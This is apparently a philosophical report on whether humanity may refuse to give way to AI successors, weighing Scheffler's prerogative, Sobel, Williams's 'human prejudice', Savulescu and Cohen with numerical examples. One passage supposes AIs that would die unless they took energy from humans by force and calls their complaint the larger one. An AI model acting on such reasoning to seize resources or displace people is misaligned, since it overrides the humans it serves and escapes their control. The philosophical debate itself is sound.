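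It may also matter that humans made the AIs dependent on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses someone who puts poison in a teapot in the morning and can still warn the victim in the afternoon. If she could either warn him or save five strangers from drowning, it seems she must warn him, so keeping quiet is worse than an ordinary failure to help. Humans who built AIs that couldn't survive without power supplied by humans, and then let the power run out, would be more like the poisoner than a passer-by. The comparison is unfair in one way, since the humans also gave the AIs their lives. But it suggests that humans owe more to AIs they have already made than to ones they might have made.

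### Whose costs count?

Even if refusing to give way only allows harm, the AIs could object to a morality that permits refusal. In *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*, Sobel imagines that Joe has two healthy kidneys and Sally will die without one of them. People complain that consequentialism demands too much of Joe by requiring him to give her a kidney. But a morality that lets him keep both leaves Sally to die, and she loses more than he would. If only the size of the loss matters, Sally has the stronger complaint. To side with Joe, we must already believe that losses morality requires people to bear matter more than losses it permits them to suffer. Consequentialists deny this, so Sobel concludes that the complaint can't be a basic reason to reject their view.

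In the case of the failing power supply, humans would lose 100 units if they had a duty to give way, while the AIs would lose 600 if humans were permitted to refuse. If humans object that the duty is too demanding, the AIs can answer that they would lose six times as much under the permission. Humans might add that the duty would bind their families for centuries without a break. Sobel replies to a similar point that people who go without help get no break from their suffering either. Likewise, the AIs would be without power for just as long as the duty would bind humans.

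Sobel sets aside cases in which the choice affects who exists. His argument therefore doesn't straightforwardly apply to successors that humans never create, since a successor that never exists can't be in Sally's position.

One might object that a moral theory isn't responsible for what it merely permits. Liam Murphy takes roughly this view and counts only the effects of what a theory requires. Sobel asks us to imagine a morality just like the ordinary one, except that everyone may do whatever they like to Joe. It doesn't require anyone to hurt him, but Joe could surely complain about how badly he would fare under it.

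The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on moral demands replies that demandingness depends on whose duty it is. If Joe has a duty to give up a kidney, the cost to Joe makes that duty demanding. Sally's death doesn't make Joe's permission to keep it demanding on her, because the permission requires nothing of her. The complaint that a morality is too demanding also doesn't always rest on the difference between doing and allowing. A duty not to kill can be very demanding on someone who will die unless she kills, although it requires her only to allow her own death. Ross's theory also shows that demandingness is separate from that distinction, because it forbids killing for the greater good but still demands a great deal.

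This reply explains what people mean when they call a duty too demanding. It explains less well why a burden on the person with the duty should matter so much more than a burden on the person who needs help. Sobel could accept the definition and still ask for that explanation, which is close to what Kagan originally asked for.

The reply also gives the AIs a complaint of their own. Suppose they will die unless they take the energy by force. They would lose 600 units under a duty not to take it, while humans would lose only 100 under a duty to hand it over. Each side can then complain about its own duty, and the AIs have the larger complaint. Humans can still answer that the energy belongs to them, or that duties not to use force are stronger than duties to help, but neither answer depends on how much humans would lose.

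## Can a species hold a permission designed for individuals?

So far, this report has assumed that "humans" in general would lose the 100 units by giving way. But Scheffler designed his prerogative for a single person, who cares more about her own projects than an impartial observer would. Humanity has no projects in this sense, since it never deliberates and nobody can ask it what it wants. If the permission has to rest on somebody's point of view, defenders of humanity need to say whose point of view that is.

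### Adding up individual permissions

The simplest answer is that each living person has an ordinary prerogative, and humanity's permission is all of these together. We then have to ask what each person would give up. In a slow decline, nobody gives up her life. For most people, the largest loss would be the children they would have liked to have. Shiller proposes artificial children instead, and the experience of adoptive parents suggests that people could love them. A few people, such as midwives and primary school teachers, would lose their work, but for most of a thousand-year decline nearly all of them would retire before their jobs disappeared.

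Losses like these can justify individual refusals. In the earlier example, 100 people would each lose one unit and the successors would gain 600. With an M of 10, each person may keep her share. If everyone does so, humanity survives and nobody has done wrong.

The difficulty comes with decisions that nobody can make alone. People can't divide a national power grid into 100 private shares, so they would have to vote on it. Suppose one woman has the deciding vote on whether to give way, and we count the successors' unlived lives as losses. If she votes to refuse, she saves one unit for herself. The successors lose 600 and the other 99 humans save 99, a net loss to others of 501. Her own unit counts for only 10 even when she gives it ten times the weight, so she has to vote to give way. So does any other voter in her position. If her vote is unlikely to be decisive, both sides of the comparison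 shrink in the same proportion, and she still has to vote to give way.

A hundred people's permissions to keep their own shares therefore don't add up to a permission to vote for keeping everything. Representation might solve this if the hundred authorised an official to refuse for them, as a client authorises a lawyer to turn down a settlement. The official would then be using their permissions instead of her own. But she could do this only for people who agreed, and some humans would like to leave their farms to the AIs. A prerogative always leaves people free to be generous. Your permission to keep your kidney doesn't let you stop your neighbour from donating hers. Individual permissions would therefore let each person decide whether to keep their share or hand it over. Humanity could easily survive on those terms, but they wouldn't justify a policy of refusal binding on everyone.

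### Favouring the people close to you

Voters usually think about their families as well as themselves. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, describe a pier with two strangers drowning on one side and your brother on the other. You can save either the strangers or your brother, and it seems plausible that you may save him. They call your reason for saving him a *reason of partiality*, a reason that comes from an attachment you value for its own sake.

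Suppose the woman with the deciding vote may also give ten times the normal weight to the losses of 20 people she loves. The weighted loss on her side rises from 10 to 210, but refusing would still leave everyone else worse off by 521 overall, so she still has to vote to give way. She could vote to refuse only if she were entitled to favour at least 56 of the 100 humans, including herself, and in a population of eight billion nobody has close ties to more than half of the others.

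Personal ties also don't reach far into the future. The people she loves will be dead long before the decline ends, and she can't be attached to a great-great-grandchild who may never exist. Her ties may justify protecting living people from a harsh or hurried decline. To justify protecting the species, she would have to be entitled to favour strangers because they are human, or humanity's survival would have to matter a great deal to her own life.

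### What would people lose if nobody died early?

Scheffler gave the lectures *The Afterlife* (2012) thirty years after his book on prerogatives, and later developed them into *Death and the Afterlife*. He argues that the "afterlife", by which he means the lives of other people after your death, matters more than people realise. He asks you to imagine that you will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. Few people would be indifferent, and few would weigh the joy that would end against the suffering before deciding whether to mind. Many would find that their projects had lost their point. A cancer researcher, for example, works towards a cure that others may find long after her death, and its value lies in the many people it would save.

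The asteroid would also kill everyone you love, so Scheffler turns to a case in which nobody dies early. In P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, humans have become infertile and no birth has been recorded for more than twenty-five years. Most people have become apathetic, and the British government runs pornography shops to keep up interest in sex in case fertility returns. Scheffler conjectures that real people would also lose confidence in the value of much of what they do. Since everyone knows that all the people now alive will die, and nobody treats this as a catastrophe, he infers that people in some respects care more about the arrival of strangers who don't yet exist than about their own survival.

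If Scheffler is right, Shiller is unfair to say that there is "something selfish" about the fear of being replaced. People who feel it may be thinking mainly of others. On Scheffler's conjecture, they would also suffer a personal loss that comfort wouldn't remove. He considers whether the last generation would fear only growing old with nobody to look after them. He imagines well-programmed robots caring for them, and can't believe that this would let them face the end of humanity calmly.

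But this is a conjecture, as Scheffler says, and a novel isn't evidence of how people would behave. He thinks some things would still matter, such as relief from severe pain and probably friendship. He also accepts that human life will end eventually, which seems to trouble hardly anyone. A decline lasting most of a thousand years falls somewhere between that remote end and the one in the novel. People alive today would still have readers, patients and descendants for centuries, so the loss would fall mainly on the last generations. They might suffer badly, and Scheffler doubts that growing up knowing the end was coming would make it easier to bear. But if each generation were half the size of the one before, the twentieth would contain about 7,600 people, and it and all later generations together only about 15,000.

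### Could the successors take the place of later generations?

Unlike the people in James's novel, who leave nobody behind, humans who gave way would leave AI successors. Scheffler discusses a similar case in a footnote, in which a new species of nonhuman persons suddenly appears as humans die out. He thinks this might be some consolation, depending on what the new species was like and how its history related to ours, but he doubts it would seem as good as human survival. People like to feel that they have a place in the world after their deaths, so that the future is like a party they had to leave early and not a gathering of strangers. He doubts that a new species could give them this feeling.

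However, his new species has no shared history with humans. AIs that humans had built, taught and lived beside for centuries could speak human languages, remember particular people and continue human traditions. The table applies his examples to both cases.

| What a person cares about | If humans die out and nobody follows | If AI successors follow |
|---|---|---|
| Curing cancer | Loses most of its point | Loses most of its point |
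| Physics, history or fiction | Loses its future audience | The successors could read it and add to it |
| Keeping a language or religion alive | Fails | Succeeds if the successors take it up |
| The survival of a family or a people | Fails | Fails, unless AIs can belong to it |
| Relief from pain | Still matters | Still matters |

Curing cancer would lose its point partly because nobody would be left to have cancer, so that loss gives little reason to keep humanity going. The serious losses would fall on people who care about a human family, a human people or humanity itself, and who couldn't accept AIs as members. If most people came to regard the AIs as their heirs, they would lose less by giving way, and a prerogative would protect less of what they have.

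A strong attachment could change the woman's vote. If she would lose 51 units because humanity's survival was one of her central projects, ten times her loss would be 510, and she could vote to refuse. But if everyone cared that much, humans would lose 5,100 units in total while the successors gained 600. Giving way would then make the world worse, and nobody would need a prerogative to reject it. If the attachment were widespread, people would need the prerogative only if the successors gained much more, and then a loss of 51 units might no longer be enough to justify her vote.

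### Humanity as a group agent

Perhaps humanity could hold the permission as a group. A state or a company is more than a list of people, because it makes decisions by a settled procedure and remains bound by its contracts after everyone who signed them has left. Humanity has no such procedure, but humans could set up an assembly to decide about succession, and the assembly could adopt the survival of the species as its goal.

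The assembly would need something of its own to lose. Otherwise we would be counting its members' 100 units twice. It is hard to see what the assembly could lose. When shareholders wind up a company, the employees may have a complaint, but hardly anyone thinks the company has one too. Mogensen suggests that autonomy could deserve respect even in a being that feels nothing. If so, perhaps an assembly could have a claim without having any welfare. But it would be strange if humans could acquire a moral permission by setting up an assembly, and the AIs could set one up too.

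Groups sometimes object that others ask too much of them. A country facing ruinous reparations can object, but on behalf of citizens who would be poor. A harder case is a small country whose citizens would all be richer if a large neighbour absorbed it. Most people think it may decline. Its citizens might want to go on governing themselves as the people they are. This suggests that belonging to a group can matter to people in ways that aren't captured by their comfort and income. It doesn't prove that a country has interests of its own, since each citizen can have this wish.

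### Is favouring humans a prejudice?

Shiller finds it understandable that creatures attached to their own existence would hesitate to accept his conclusion, but he distrusts such attachments because they lead to biases in favour of people's own sex, subculture, race and species. If he is right, a voter who gives extra weight to strangers because they are human is like one who does so because they are white.

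Bernard Williams, whose objection about integrity led Scheffler to the prerogative, defended favouring humans in his essay "The Human Prejudice". *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) explains that Williams begins by denying that there is any cosmic point of view from which things are important or unimportant. For Williams, humans matter more *to us*, and that can be a basic reason to favour them, without any claim that they matter more absolutely. If we hear that humans are trapped in a burning building, we try to rescue them without asking what else is true of them. Racists, by contrast, have tended to offer further reasons, such as claims about intelligence, which turned out to be rationalisations.

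Peter Singer and others would replace concern for humans with concern for properties such as self-awareness or the capacity to suffer. Williams asks why those properties matter. If the answer is that people value them, he replies that people also value humanity. If the answer is that the world is "simply better" for containing them, he thinks these critics have brought back the cosmic point of view.

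Williams then imagines aliens, wiser and better than humans, who conclude that the universe would be better off without human prejudices, or without humans. Someone who cares only about which beings have the best qualities may have to side with the aliens. Williams thinks humans could resist out of loyalty to their species, and compares this to a people defending its culture against a group that wants to dominate or assimilate it. He acknowledges that such loyalties often come with lies and violence.

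One of his points applies much better to animals than to AIs. *finding humanity in movie aliens* (2002), a Daily Princetonian article on one of his lectures, reports that he distinguished the human prejudice from racism and sexism on the ground that nobody expects animals to speak up for their rights, as members of oppressed races and sexes have done. AI successors could speak up very well, and could ask humans why species should decide who gets the land. In this respect, favouring humans over AIs is closer to racism than favouring humans over cows is.

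### What Savulescu thinks we owe the gods

Savulescu replied to Williams in an essay about what we owe "the gods", his term for greatly enhanced beings. According to Grau, he argues that racists could also treat race as a basic reason and stop offering excuses for it, but that this would hardly make racism any better. He also thinks species membership is arbitrary because it depends on chromosomes or on who can breed with whom. He thinks people wouldn't much mind if half the human population turned out to be made of silicon. He concludes that personhood is what people really value, and that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line".

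He does allow a human to resist superior beings who try to kill her for the sake of a better world, because self-interest can give her a reason to act against her moral duty. Grau objects that this doesn't answer Williams's question, which was whether someone who rejects the human prejudice could justify resistance *morally*. Self-interest would also be a weak defence of Refuse, since a slow decline threatens nobody's life. Singer answers more directly that he would reject what he calls the tribal instinct and accept the verdict if a fair and well-informed judge found that removing humanity was the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery.

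Grau replies to the silicon example that Williams uses "human" in its ordinary sense rather than a biologist's. It refers to the kind to which we belong, and people had this concept long before they knew about genes. Patrone's *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu, and Grau reads it as making a similar suggestion. The silicon people would count as human in the ordinary sense, so it is no objection to Williams that nobody minds what they are made of.

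This is a good reply, but it makes Williams less useful for defending Refuse. If people made of silicon can be human because they have always lived as humans do, AIs who grew up in human families might be human too. Loyalty to humanity would then include loyalty to the successors. A defender could exclude them on the ground that engineers designed them, but would then have to explain why a being's origin matters so much. That seems no easier than explaining why its chromosomes matter so much.

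### A weaker loyalty with a reason behind it

In their later chapter, Pugh and colleagues look for a better basis for favouring humans. They first change the burning building example so that the humans inside are permanently unconscious. The case for mobilising every resource then seems much weaker, and they think you must save a kindly alien before one of these humans. But if the human and the alien are both persons, it seems plausible that you may save the human. They suggest that a shared history could explain this, because only humans took part in developing the capacities that separate people from other animals. Successors who inherited human culture would share some of that history, but not the biological part.

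Pugh and colleagues think this reason is very weak. It applies only after you have met the duties you owe to all persons, and they cite Jeff McMahan's view that it could at most justify doing "marginally more" for humans. The woman with the deciding vote might then multiply other humans' losses by 1.1 instead of 10. Their 99 units would count as about 109, compared with the successors' gain of 600. Such a weak reason could decide her vote only if failing to create the successors didn't count as a loss to them, and in that case humanity would hardly need the reason to justify refusing.

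The same chapter discusses G. A. Cohen, who defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. Pugh and colleagues illustrate this with the Great Pyramid, which you might refuse to demolish even if you could build a finer one on the same spot. A family might also keep a shabby dining table because of the conversations they had around it. Cohen thought that people have a reason like the family's to preserve human beings, namely that "they are us".

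Cohen's view fits replacement better than the drowning brother case does, because it can apply to a species whose members all die naturally. But Cohen accepts that enough new value can justify replacing what exists, although people should still regret the loss. Pugh and colleagues also worry that his view may be merely status quo bias. One way to test this is to imagine that AIs had always lived on Earth, and that someone proposed replacing them with humans, whose lives would be far worse. Almost nobody would support this. Cohen's view can explain why, since it would protect the AIs too, but the difference in how well their lives go is enough to explain it.

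### Does Williams answer Kagan?

Loyalty explains why humans might refuse to give way, but that meets only part of Kagan's three-part test. Williams doesn't say how much better the aliens' world would have to be before loyalty no longer justified refusing. Loyalty also tends to require things of people, not just permit them. If humans who sided with the aliens would be collaborators, a generation that chose to give way to AIs might seem to have betrayed humanity rather than done something admirable.

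Williams would probably have rejected Kagan's test. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) quotes his warning against hoping that humanity's whole hold on the world can be "justified before a higher court". He thinks people who try will either deceive themselves or come to hate humanity. An outline for teaching the essay, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, asks why partiality should be exempt from justification when it departs from equality. It also points out that people who deny that humans are more important are also judging from a human point of view. This second point is convincing. If there is no cosmic point of view, impartial concern and loyalty are both human values, and neither takes priority by default. Grau accepts much of this, since he thinks Williams has no real argument against someone who values sentience and rationality but not humanity.

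If there is no cosmic point of view, calling the successors' world better must mean that it is better by standards humans accept. If those standards include loyalty to humanity, the successors' world may not be better, in which case humanity needs no permission to refuse it. If it is still better by those standards, because people value happiness and friendship wherever they occur, then that value conflicts with loyalty to humanity. Williams doesn't say which should prevail.

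John Cottingham's view, which Pugh and colleagues also discuss, comes closer to what Kagan wanted. Cottingham thinks a form of partiality is justified if it has a place in most plausible plans for human flourishing. This test supports love of family but not racism, because people flourish better without racism. Concern for humanity's survival might also pass if Scheffler is right to conjecture that people can't pursue their projects wholeheartedly without expecting later generations to exist. The point of view on which he based the original prerogative would then depend partly on the future of the species.

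Pugh and colleagues object that Cottingham's test would justify racism if racism helped people flourish. They add that both Cottingham and Scheffler doubt that partiality for humanity can be justified in this way. The AIs could also complain that a test which considers only *human* flourishing assumes the disputed prejudice. Even if the test is sound, it supports refusal only if people need later generations to be human in order to flourish. If people could care about AI successors as they now care about their own descendants, they could give way and still flourish.
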